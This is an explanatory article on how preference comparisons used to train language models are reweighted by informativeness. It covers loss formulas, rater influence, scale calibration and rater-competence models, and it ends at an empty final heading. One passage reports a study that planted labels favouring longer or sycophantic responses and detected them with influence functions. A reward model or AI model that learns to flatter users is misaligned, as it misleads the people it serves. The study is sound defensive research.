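# Whose judgments count more when training data is reweighted by informativeness

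## What does it mean to reweight training data by informativeness?

Developers train AI language models in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. After this stage it is fluent and knows a good deal, but it does not reliably answer questions helpfully or decline dangerous requests. To train it to do so, developers use people's judgments. They show a person, called a rater, two outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better. Each answer is one comparison, and developers use many thousands of comparisons to adjust the model.

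Reweighting training data by informativeness means giving more weight to the comparisons that should teach the model most. Some comparisons correct a mistake the model was making, some repeat what thousands of others have already established, and some are misclicks. Anyone reweighting the data has to decide which comparisons teach the most and how to make them count for more. Methods from 2025 and 2026 differ on both points, and some keep the same comparisons that others discard.

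### From comparisons to a trained model

An early and influential example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine outputs, giving 6 to 36 comparisons. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The researchers then trained a reward model, a second network that scores an output for a given prompt, to predict the contractors' choices. They used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to adjust the language model so that its outputs earned high scores. They acknowledged that the resulting model follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

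To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of output y for prompt x, then the chance that a rater prefers output a to output b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 3 points gives a 95% chance. Now write g for the score of the output the rater chose minus the score of the one the rater rejected. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss small, summed over all comparisons:

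loss = −log σ(g).

The loss is about 0.05 when g = 3, 0.69 when g = 0 and 3.05 when g = −3, so the penalty is heavy when the scores rank the pair in the wrong order. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that the Bradley–Terry model is useful for its simple loss rather than for capturing every source of variation in preferences. The model leaves out differences between raters, for example, because it uses a single r for everybody.

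Many developers now skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov and colleagues, introduced a method, DPO for short, that trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It keeps the loss above but reads the score off the language model itself:

r(x, y) = λ log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the output, π₀ is the probability that a frozen earlier copy assigns to it, and λ is a fixed constant. A further term depends only on the prompt and cancels in the difference between two scores. An output has a high score if training has made it more likely. People call this score the implicit reward, so g is the implicit reward gap.

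Adding weights takes one more symbol. Number the comparisons i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and minimize

weighted loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · (−log σ(gᵢ)).

The number wᵢ is the nominal weight of comparison i. Ordinary training sets every wᵢ to 1. A weight of 2 has the same effect on the loss as including the comparison twice, and a weight of 0 removes it.

Even before reweighting, when all comparisons have equal weight, some influence the model more than others. In DPO, the gradient, which determines the direction and size of each change to the model, contains a factor σ(−g) for each comparison (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025, *What Matters in Data for DPO?*). This factor is 0.05 when a comparison confirms the model's current scores at g = 3, and about twenty times larger, 0.95, when it contradicts them just as strongly at g = −3.

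### Weighting, filtering and collecting

Multiplying each comparison's loss by a weight is the most visible way to favor some comparisons. Filtering is a cruder version in which every weight is 0 or 1. In *RightDiff* (2026), for example, a reward model judges each comparison eight times after a first round of training. The next round uses 5,000 "boundary" comparisons, which the model got right two to six times, and drops those it always or never got right.

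A developer can also intervene earlier, by choosing which comparisons to collect. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), ten variants of a reward model each predict the answer to a possible question, and the variance of their predictions measures how uncertain the answer is. A developer who uses this variance to pick the next question can also pick whom to ask. Collection is harder to check afterwards than weighting or filtering, because weights are stored in a file and filtered comparisons can still be recovered, but a question nobody asked leaves no data.

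### Three meanings of "informative"

The methods also use "informativeness" to mean different things. Some measure surprise, meaning how strongly the rater's choice contradicts the model's current scores. Others measure how uncertain the model is about the answer, and so how much an answer should reduce that uncertainty. A third group measures how likely the recorded choice is to be correct rather than a slip.

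All of these have simple versions that use only the gap g. Surprise can be measured by the factor σ(−g) from the gradient, and likely correctness by σ(g), the probability p that the model itself gives to the rater's choice. Uncertainty can be measured by the entropy of p, which is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) and is highest at even odds. The table gives their values for three comparisons.

| Comparison | Gap g | Surprise | Uncertainty (bits) | Likely correctness |
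|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: scores strongly favor the rater's choice | 3 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| B: scores are level | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C: scores strongly favor the other output | −3 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Weighting by surprise ranks C highest and A lowest, and weighting by likely correctness reverses that order. The reversal holds for any choice of numbers because σ(g) and σ(−g) always add up to 1. Weighting by uncertainty ranks B highest and gives A and C equal weight. Uncertainty is a property of the question, so one can compute it before any rater has answered, whereas the other two weights depend on which answer the rater gave.

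The choice of measure matters most for comparison C. The gap is −3 whether the rater misread the prompt or noticed something the model has yet to learn. In the second case, C is the most valuable item in the table.

B is ambiguous too. Scores can be equal because the model has seen too few similar comparisons, or because people are evenly divided on such pairs. More data helps only in the first case. It should reduce the variance across several reward models, but entropy stays high for as long as people remain divided.

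### What recent methods favor, and what they gain

Difficulty-based selection shows how widely advice on choosing data can differ. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) keep the 10% of comparisons with the smallest gap, as measured by a model that has already gone through preference training. They argue from entropy that a gap near zero means the model is uncertain and so has a lot to learn. But they sort by the signed value of the gap, which puts large negative gaps ahead of those near zero, so their ranking puts C first even though their argument supports B. How much this matters depends on how often the selecting model contradicts the raters. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of their own training raters 72% of the time. If the selecting model disagreed with raters that often, 28% of the comparisons would have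 negative gaps, and the selected 10% would all come from that group.

The gains are modest. Qi and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better output higher. Models trained on the selected tenth of the data beat those trained on a random tenth on all four datasets. The selected tenth beat the full data on one of them, the only one with human judgments, scoring 70.6% against 70.1%. On another, it scored 75.9% against 78.1% for the full data. With DPO, the length-corrected win rate changed by between roughly zero and 2.4 percentage points relative to the full data. Matching the full dataset with a tenth of the comparisons is still useful.

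Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recommend the opposite. They split a dataset in two, train models on one half, and measure the loss on the other. They then discard the comparisons with the highest loss, which made up half of the total in their main experiment. Because the loss is −log σ(g), the comparisons with the lowest loss have the largest gaps, so their method keeps the ones that Qi and colleagues discard. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for one model and from 15.5% to 25.3% for another.

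Gao and colleagues tested whether the hard comparisons were mislabeled by reversing the labels of the hardest 40%, and performance did not recover. They think hard comparisons are too difficult for a small model to learn. In support of this, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

Both teams report gains on the same dataset, UltraFeedback, so neither keeping the hard examples nor keeping the easy ones can be a general rule. The teams used different selecting models and different starting models, and either difference could explain the conflict. The large gains also look fragile. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the easy-half method on a different model in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*. The raw win rate rose by about 3 points over plain DPO, but the length-corrected rate fell from 25.2% to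 20.7%. Pan and colleagues find similar disagreement in earlier work on whether large or moderate quality gaps between the two outputs help more.

Adaptive margins give stronger preferences a larger margin in the loss, which becomes −log σ(g − m), where m is the margin by which the chosen output's score should lead. The margin acts as a weight because it changes the factor in the gradient from σ(−g) to σ(m − g). With g = 2, a margin of 2 raises this factor from 0.12 to 0.50. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) ask which of two preferences is stronger and use the weaker one's gap as the margin for the stronger one. In their main experiment, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 11.7% with plain DPO to 14.2%. Multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference, the more obvious approach, gave 11.0%.

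In a second version of the method, Chittepu and colleagues gave every preference equal representation instead of letting strong ones appear more often. Accuracy at predicting held-out choices rose from 71% to 80%. It improved on weak preferences but fell somewhat on strong ones, and the model's written answers were worse than with the strength-based version. They suspect that the weak preferences are partly noise. *PRInTS* (2025), on reward models for long information searches, also treats strength as a sign of likely correctness, giving close calls less weight because they may reflect annotation errors.

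Most of this evidence comes from UltraFeedback, where AI models supplied the judgments. *ResponseRank* (2025) instead tests strength-based training on MultiPref, which records annotators' expertise and how strongly they said they preferred a response. One variant matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training on RewardBench with about 30% fewer comparisons. Another, which inferred preference strength from how quickly annotators answered, performed poorly.

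Weights can also be learned through a search instead of set by the hand-made formula. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where people compare AI models, and a small trusted "target" set. They trained a reward model and computed how its loss on the target set would change if each comparison's weight went up slightly. They then lowered the weights of comparisons that would increase the loss, raised the weights of those that would reduce it, and repeated the process. With science, mathematics and coding comparisons as the target, the loss on unseen examples of that kind fell from 0.663 to 0.557. Even odds on every pair would give a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model was barely better than a coin toss. In a separate test against filtering, weighting gave a loss of 0.578, compared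 with 0.619 for the best filter.

"Informative" here means useful for predicting the target set, so whoever assembles that set determines what gets more weight. Driss and colleagues also trained a version of the weighting rule that computes a weight from a comparison's text alone, then applied it to comparisons they had not used to train it.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, do without a trusted set. They look for weights that keep the model's preferences stable when a prompt is translated into Chinese and back. To test the method, they reversed 20% of the labels in a dataset of human judgments on summaries. The untouched comparisons received an average weight of 0.72 and the reversed ones 0.33, and an AI judge preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of a model trained with plain DPO 62% of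 the time. When they reversed 40% of the labels in a dialogue dataset, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50. The reversed labels were artificial errors made at random, so the experiment does not cover raters with unusual views, who depart from the majority in a pattern.

Yang and colleagues go further. Their program gives an existing comparison a weight w between 0 and 1, generally higher when the model's scores already match the recorded choice. The remaining 1 − w goes to a new pair of outputs that the model has written and a reward model has ranked. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 47.5%, compared with 39.3% when both sources got equal weight. GPT-4 supplied the original labels in this experiment. Applied to human labels, the same rule would shift weight from people whose choices contradict the model to the reward model's rankings.

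These formulas take a prompt, two outputs and a choice, and return a number. They don't take the rater's identity as an input, but when the data come from people, a particular rater made each choice. Suppose one rater's choices mostly look like comparison A and another's mostly look like comparison C. Weighting by likely correctness gives the first rater about twenty times the nominal weight of the second, while weighting by surprise favors the second, even though nobody set out to rank the two people. Whose judgments count more when a method scores examples, and what could justify the difference to the people whose judgments count less?

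## How does a weight on examples become influence for people?

Two raters can have the same nominal weight on every comparison and still shape a reward model to very different degrees. Nominal weight is a multiplier in the training loss. Effective influence is how much the trained model would change if someone removed or reversed a rater's judgments. It depends on the weight, but also on how many items the rater judged, which ones, and how the rater tends to answer. Developers determine much of this when they assign work and design the answer form, so raters can gain or lose influence before any weighting method runs.

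### A rater's pull on the model

In each training step, the model's parameters move in the direction that lowers the weighted loss. Every comparison contributes to this movement, and adding up one rater's contributions gives that rater's pull:

pull of a rater = Σᵢ wᵢ · σ(−gᵢ) · ∇gᵢ, summed over the comparisons the rater judged.

As before, wᵢ is the nominal weight and gᵢ is the score gap. The gradient ∇gᵢ is the direction in which changing the parameters widens the gap fastest.

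A rater who judges more items adds more terms to the sum, and one who often contradicts the current model adds larger terms, because the surprise factor σ(−g) is larger. The rater's choice sets the sign of ∇g, and in some methods a strongly stated preference also raises w. The items being compared affect the direction of ∇g. If all of a rater's comparisons concern medical advice, their gradients point in similar directions and add up. If nobody else judged such questions, removing the rater changes the model more, because no other judgments constrain those scores.

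Influence can be very unequal even when nominal weights are equal, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model to 57,477 votes from the comparison website Chatbot Arena and searched for the votes that most affected the ranking. Removing two votes changed which model came first, which they confirmed by refitting the ranking without them. Every win or loss had the same nominal weight, but in these two votes the second-placed model, GPT-4-1106-preview, had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, so the surprise factor was very high. The top two models must have been almost level, so the votes affected the order much more than the scores. On MT-bench, a smaller benchmark with carefully designed questions and expert judges, it took the removal of 92 of 3,355 votes to change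 the leader.

A judgment's measured influence can differ greatly depending on whether it is removed or reversed. Removing it takes away a pull of w · σ(−g) · ∇g. Reversing it takes away the same pull and adds one toward the other output, with the factor σ(g). Because σ(g) and σ(−g) add up to 1, the total change is w · ∇g, whatever the gap. A judgment that confirms the model's scores at g = 3 therefore has a factor of 0.05 when removed and 1 when reversed. Raters who usually side with the majority look almost dispensable by the removal test, even though their agreement keeps the scores where they are.

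### How many raters does a weighted dataset contain?

Suppose 100 raters supply 10,000 comparisons, and ten of them supply 4,000. A weighting method gives those ten raters' comparisons an average weight of 1.5 and everyone else's a weight of 1. The ten raters then hold 4,000 × 1.5 = 6,000 units of weight, the same as the other ninety combined. A tenth of the raters therefore hold half the total weight, averaging 600 units each, nine times the average for the others.

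One can summarize this concentration as an effective number of raters. Write W for the total nominal weight of one rater's comparisons, and sum over raters:

effective number = (ΣW)² / ΣW².

If all 100 raters had the same W, the result would be 100. Here it is 12,000² / (10 × 600² + 90 × 66.7²), which is 36. If raters' personal quirks were independent and equally large, the weighted result would be as noisy as a plain average over 36 people.

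Weighting caused only part of the drop. Even with every weight at 1, the prolific raters would have 400 units each and the effective number would be 50. A developer could restore the effective number to 100 by dividing each rater's weights by that rater's total, so that everyone has the same W. But then a single comparison from someone who judged very few would move the model a great deal, even if it was a mistake.

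The effective number uses only nominal weights, so it can be a poor guide to effective influence. Ten prolific raters with a 50% share have less influence than that share suggests if they mostly confirm what the model has already learned, and more if they regularly contradict it.

### Firm and hesitant choosers

People also differ in response style, the habits of answering that carry over from item to item. Suppose two raters both think output A is better than output B by one unit of score, and each chooses A with probability σ(β), where β is the rater's sensitivity. A firm chooser with β = 3 picks A 95% of the time, and a hesitant chooser with β = 0.5 picks A 62% of the time. Suppose also that the model still scores the outputs equally, so every answer has the same surprise factor. Over 100 such comparisons, the firm chooser's answers favor A by 95 to 5, a net of 90, and the hesitant chooser's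 by 62 to 38, a net of 24. The firm chooser moves the model toward A almost four times as much, although both raters prefer A by the same amount and have the same nominal weight.

Hesitation can also reduce the number of comparisons a rater supplies. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) asked eight mental health clinicians to rate five possible answers to a clinical question from 0 to 100. They then turned the ratings into comparisons between pairs of answers, leaving out ties. A clinician who gives five different ratings supplies ten comparisons, while one who rates one answer high and the other four equally low supplies only four.

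Lamparth and colleagues allowed for such habits by giving each clinician a slope, which serves as β, and an offset in the Bradley–Terry model. They assumed that most of the differences between clinicians were legitimate, since some experts accept a wider range of answers and others are stricter. The fitted slope also changes how strongly a clinician's choices affect the estimated scores, so it acts as a weight, much like the weights that other statistical models base on estimated competence.

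### Wide and narrow use of a scale

The effect of rating style is easier to see with scores. Suppose Ines and Omar each give output A 55 points and output B 50, while Ruth gives A 0 and B 100. B wins with an average of 66.7 to A's 36.7, although two of the three raters prefer A, because Ruth's 100-point gap outweighs the other two raters' 5-point gaps.

The usual correction is to standardize each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Ines's and Omar's scores then become +1 for A and −1 for B, and Ruth's become the reverse. The averages are +0.33 for A and −0.33 for B, so A wins.

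With only two items, standardizing preserves just the order of each rater's scores, so the result is a majority vote. Raters usually score more than two, so suppose these three have scored hundreds of other outputs, with a standard deviation of 10 points for Ines and Omar and 50 for Ruth. Ines and Omar now each prefer A by half a standard deviation and Ruth prefers B by two, so B wins again. Whether the correction changes the winner depends on how the raters scored other items.

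Some researchers deliberately keep only the order of each annotator's scores. In *ReasonEdit* (2026), annotators scored written critiques of edited images from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted each score to a percentile among that annotator's own scores before averaging. They also dropped one annotator for "severe structural bias".

The case against such corrections is that how someone uses a scale can carry meaning. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) kept people's raw estimates of how likely an event was. Someone who never goes above 95 may be unwilling to call anything certain, and standardizing would erase that. The argument is strongest when the numbers have a fixed meaning, as probabilities do, and weaker for a scale of "how good is this answer?", where Ines and Ruth have no guidance on what 50 points should stand for.

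Raters also differ in ways other than a shift or stretch of the scale. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied harm ratings of AI-generated images on a scale from 0 to 4. As East Asian raters' scores rose from 1 to 3, trained raters did not become consistently more likely to call the image unsafe. Yet East Asian raters separated broad levels of harm about as well as other groups did. Standardizing cannot correct this kind of difference because it only shifts and stretches the whole scale.

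Asking for comparisons instead of scores avoids some of the problem. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge the same Chinese paintings both ways. The experts' agreement was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings, where 1 means identical rankings. The gain was larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception. But comparisons alone do not give scores on a meaningful scale, so Zhao and colleagues used the ratings that experts agreed on to set the scale.

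### Stated strength of preference

How raters use the scale matters again when the form also asks how much better an output is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) let annotators call a response slightly better, better or much better, and multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3. A "much better" therefore counts three times as much as a "slightly better". A rater who judges 100 comparisons and says "much better" 60 times, "better" 30 times and "slightly better" 10 times has a total weight of 250. A rater who says "much better" 10 times, "better" 30 times and "slightly better" 60 times has a total weight of 150.

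Multiplying the loss by strength raised the reward model's RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7, while using strength as a margin left it at 91.5. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the multiplied loss for its Bradley–Terry reward models. But Chittepu and colleagues got better results with margins when they used DPO.

Three to five people judged most items. For each item, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar answers, rounded the result, and used that single strength in the loss instead of entering each annotator's strength separately. They dropped items where even those three answers were far apart, and items where the average rounded to zero. If the answers are 1, 2, 2 and −3, the item enters training with a strength of 2, and the annotator who answered −3 has no influence on it. This reduces the effect of one person's extreme style, but it also excludes a lone dissenter before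 the loss assigns any weights. The usual measure of agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the averaging and the first round of filtering. Some of that rise is automatic, because the researchers measured agreement after removing disagreement.

The multipliers are hard to defend. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, point out that the Bradley–Terry model gives no basis for deciding whether a strong preference should count twice or three times as much as a weak one. They make the same complaint about soft labels, which treat a strong preference as, say, a 95% chance that the chosen output is better and a negligible one as 65%. With these labels, a strong preference widens the gap g until it reaches 2.94, while a negligible one widens it only to 0.62 and narrows it if it is already larger. A rater's choice of words therefore changes an example's effect on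 training even when no explicit weight is applied.

As an alternative, Afsharrad and colleagues learn from the data how large a score gap each label stands for. On unseen comparisons, their models predicted the stated strength to within one level about 85% of the time. However, the method uses the same thresholds for everyone, so it treats "much better" the same whether a rater says it daily or almost never.

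Ignoring the strength of preferences has a drawback too, because it discards useful information. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 39 people in Thailand to 1,020 questions about social attitudes, on an 11-point scale. They used some people's answers to predict how the others' answers would spread across the scale. With yes-or-no answers, a trained predictor did hardly better than a form of averaging. With five points it matched averaging with about 44% fewer people, and with eleven points it needed 54% fewer. To estimate how many people fall below a given score, averaging uses only which side of that score each answer is on. The extra detail in finer answers is useful for prediction whether or not strong preferences ought to count for more.

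### Calibrating each rater

Rather than flatten everyone's scale in the same way, one can estimate each person's habits. Raj (2026) does this in *PEBS*, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The method starts from an ordinary reward model that has learned from everyone's comparisons. It then fits a line for each rater:

rater's score = c + k · r + noise.

Here r is the reward model's score for the output. The offset c measures how generous the rater is, and the slope k is how much the rater's score changes when r rises by one unit.

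A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so the method moves each rater's estimates toward the population average. For the slope,

adjusted k = ω · (rater's own k) + (1 − ω) · (average k), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

τ² is the variance of true slopes across people, and V measures the uncertainty in this rater's own estimated slope. When V equals τ², the result lies halfway between the rater's own slope and the average slope. As the rater supplies more ratings, V falls and the rater's own slope counts for more. The same method applies to the offset.

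Raj tested this on 1,394 participants in PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. With one line for everyone, the typical error in predicting a person's held-out scores was 25.5 points. Separate lines without shrinkage reduced it to 23.7, and PEBS reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% below the single line. On PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the reduction was 9.7%. On MultiPref, where answers are ordered categories instead of numbers, the error fell by only 0.5%, against a forecast of 18%.

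These results show that style is real and predictable, but correcting for it does less for influence than one might expect from the numbers. Most of the improvement on PRISM came from the offset, which gave a 7.5% reduction when corrected alone, against 0.7% for the slope alone. An offset cancels when one subtracts two scores from the same rater, and a positive slope keeps the scores in the same order, so neither affects which of two outputs that rater prefers. Raj proves and then confirms that PEBS predicts held-out choices exactly as often as the single line does, 68.3% of the time. PEBS also leaves the reward model unchanged, so any influence that firm or extreme raters gained during training remains.

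Influence can shift if a developer relabels comparisons with the corrected scores and trains a new model on the new labels. Raj tried this with DPO, and accuracy on people not in the training data rose by 12.9 percentage points for one language model and 8.8 for another.

The slope is also ambiguous. Someone's scores may barely follow r because they use a narrow part of the scale, or because they care about qualities that r leaves out. Raj reports that differences in slope on PRISM come mainly from what people value and much less from noise in their ratings. Shrinking slopes toward the average therefore removes some of those differences, especially for people with few ratings, and predictions got worse for 28% of participants. For this reason, Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters.

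### Measuring influence directly

The most direct way to measure a rater's influence is leave-one-rater-out retraining, which compares a model trained on everyone's judgments with one trained without that rater's. This can take many training runs, because training is partly random and the differences between runs can hide the effect of one person. To measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples, one at a time, from the training data of a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. The same design would take 5,050 runs for the 100 raters in the earlier example.

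Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Choose a quantity f, such as the model's loss on a set of test comparisons. The influence of comparison i on f is

−∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the comparison's loss and H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. The formula gives the rate at which f would change if the weight of comparison i went up slightly. The factor H⁻¹ reduces the influence of a comparison in directions that the rest of the data already fixes firmly. To estimate the effect of leaving out a rater, one multiplies each of the rater's comparisons by its nominal weight, adds up their influences, reverses the sign and divides by the number of comparisons in the dataset.

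The sum is only an approximation. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that the predicted effects of removing whole groups of examples correlated well with the actual ones, but could be far off in size. Such predictions are good enough to rank raters by influence, but not to measure how much each one matters. More recent work is less encouraging for large models. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) finds the standard formula comparatively inaccurate for models with very many parameters and proposes a corrected version. In the *LoRIF* experiment, one fast method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.36 with the results of retraining.

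Adding up influences also ignores overlap between examples, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains. Suppose only two raters object to a certain kind of misleading answer. Removing either one leaves the other's objections in the data, so each may seem to matter little, but removing both would leave the model with no objections to learn from. Leave-one-rater-out retraining has the same problem. *Under the Influence* (2026) also warns that leave-one-out effects are very sensitive to randomness in training and can miss the effects of groups. A sensible compromise is to find candidates with the approximation and then refit without them to check, as Huang and colleagues did for votes.

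Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to reward models in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They trained on 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses after planting errors in them. In one version, they switched 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer response. In another, they switched 4.17% to favor the more sycophantic response, which flatters the user or agrees too readily. They then computed each comparison's influence on the loss over a validation set of good examples, and flagged the comparisons that increased it. A switched label ranked above an unchanged one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% for guessing and about 60% for other scoring methods.

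Min and colleagues also looked for errors already in the data. Among the 100 original comparisons their method flagged most strongly for length, human reviewers judged 47 to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. But they judged 38 of the flagged labels correct and the other 15 ties. Lowering the weight of all 100 would have reduced the influence of many raters who had made no mistake.

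The results depend heavily on the validation set. To catch a bias toward long answers, Min and colleagues used examples in which the better response was short. Performance fell when they used long ones or an unselected mixture, and taking the examples from a different dataset reduced the 80% to 62%. As few as 50 well-chosen examples were enough.

In their last experiment, the whole validation set comes from Alice, a simulated expert who labels 432 comparisons using a formula that rewards correctness, coherence and complexity and penalizes length. Bob, a simulated non-expert, labels 8,218 comparisons with different priorities. Influence functions identify which of Bob's labels help or hurt the model's predictions of Alice's choices, and a program adjusts Bob's priorities accordingly. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%. The simulation assumes that both see the same qualities in each response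 and differ only in how much they value each quality. Bob's labels count as harmful because they differ from Alice's, and if Bob had labeled the validation set, the same calculation would have classified Alice's labels as harmful.

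## How do statistical models decide which raters are competent?

Most annotation projects have no rater whose labels can serve as the standard. Developers can mix in gold questions, which are test items with answers fixed in advance, but someone has to decide those answers, and raters spend paid time on the questions. Since the 1970s, statisticians have also been able to estimate each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the raters.

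### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often each observer makes errors in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true answer. With the true answers, one could score the observers. With the observers' accuracies, one could work out which answers are probably true. Having neither, one can start from a guess and go back and forth:

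1. Guess the true answer to each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each rater against these guesses.
3. Recompute how probable each answer is, giving more weight to raters with higher scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, crediting raters in proportion to how probable their answers now are, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla answer ten yes-or-no questions. All three agree on five. Carla is the only one to disagree on three questions, Anna on one and Ben on one. Scored against the majority answer, Anna and Ben each have an accuracy of 0.9 and Carla has 0.7.

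Step 3 changes little where Anna and Ben agree. But on the question where Anna stood alone, her vote and Ben's now cancel because their scores are equal, so the answer depends on Carla's vote. That vote is 70% likely to be correct, so Carla gets 0.7 of a point instead of a full point. The same happens where Ben stood alone. Carla's estimated accuracy is 0.65 after one round and settles at 0.63, while Anna's and Ben's settle at 0.89. Nobody has checked any of the answers, so even if Carla was right all three times she stood alone, the calculation would still give the other answer a 97% probability on those questions.

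This is a simplified version in which a rater is equally accurate whatever the truth is. The full model estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, a table of the probability of every answer given every possible truth. It can represent a clinician who often misses an illness but rarely diagnoses one that isn't there. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) identifies sparse data as the main weakness. With five possible answers, the table has 25 entries, which can't be estimated reliably from a rater's judgments of a dozen items. The procedure can also settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the initial guess matters.

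### Carelessness and difficulty

Some paid annotators choose bad labels to maximize their earnings. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) introduces a model that accounts for them. In MACE, each rater has some probability of giving the correct answer and otherwise answers carelessly, following a personal guessing habit such as always clicking the first option. The model estimates both the probability and the habit without using questions whose answers are already known.

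The number a differs from accuracy because careless answers can be right by luck. With two options and even guesses, a rater with a = 0.8 is right 90% of the time. Knowing a rater's habit also helps interpret their individual answers. If someone always clicks "yes" when careless, their "no" is strong evidence and their "yes" is much weaker. For a question with five options, MACE needs only five numbers per rater, while the confusion matrix has 20 that can vary freely. But MACE assumes that an attentive rater is never wrong, so it counts both honest mistakes and careful dissent as carelessness.

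GLAD, another model in the survey by Jin and colleagues, also accounts for item difficulty. A rater with expertise e answers an item of difficulty d correctly with probability σ(e / D), where D = exp(d). A rater with e = 2 has an 88% chance of answering correctly when D = 1 and a 62% chance when D = 4. An error on a hard item therefore lowers a rater's estimated expertise less than an error on an easy one.

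### Sensitivity in comparisons

Comparisons need a different treatment because their difficulty depends on how close the two outputs' scores are. Even a careful rater finds it hard to tell nearly equal outputs apart. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model accounts for this but treats all raters alike, and *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) notes that it performs badly when raters vary in reliability.

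CrowdBT, an extension from 2013, gives each rater a number η between 0 and 1. Writing Δ for the score of output a minus the score of output b, the model is

P(a preferred to b) = η · σ(Δ) + (1 − η) · σ(−Δ).

A rater with η = 1 follows the ordinary model, one with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η = 0 follows the scores in reverse. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, point out that CrowdBT needs gold questions for its starting values. They prefer to put each rater's sensitivity β inside the curve, as several later models do:

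P(a preferred to b) = σ(β · Δ).

The formulas describe different kinds of unreliability. When the scores differ by 1, a CrowdBT rater with η = 0.8 and a rater with β = 0.57 both choose the better output 64% of the time. When the scores differ by 6, the CrowdBT rater chooses it only 80% of the time and the other rater 97%. The CrowdBT formula suits people who misclick or misread the instructions, while the β formula suits people who have trouble with fine distinctions.

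Shejole and colleagues alternate between estimating scores and sensitivities, much as Dawid and Skene alternate between estimating answers and accuracies. A rater's sensitivity, β, rises with the total amount by which the outputs they chose outscore the ones they rejected. Choosing the lower-scoring output reduces β more when the score gap is wide. These gaps are calculated from the current scores, which depend partly on the other raters' choices.

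Once β is in the formula, it works as a weight. A comparison's pull on the reward model becomes β · σ(−βg) · ∇g, so a rater with a higher β moves the scores more. In the earlier example, the firm chooser (β = 3) had almost four times the net pull of the hesitant one (β = 0.5) before this weighting. Weighting by β multiplies that ratio by six, to about 22.

Estimating how precise each rater is makes good statistical sense if all raters perceive a single list of true scores with more or less noise. Under that assumption, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* that when raters differ in precision, a model that estimates the differences gives less variable scores, in large samples, than one that ignores them.

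### How much weight does accuracy deserve?

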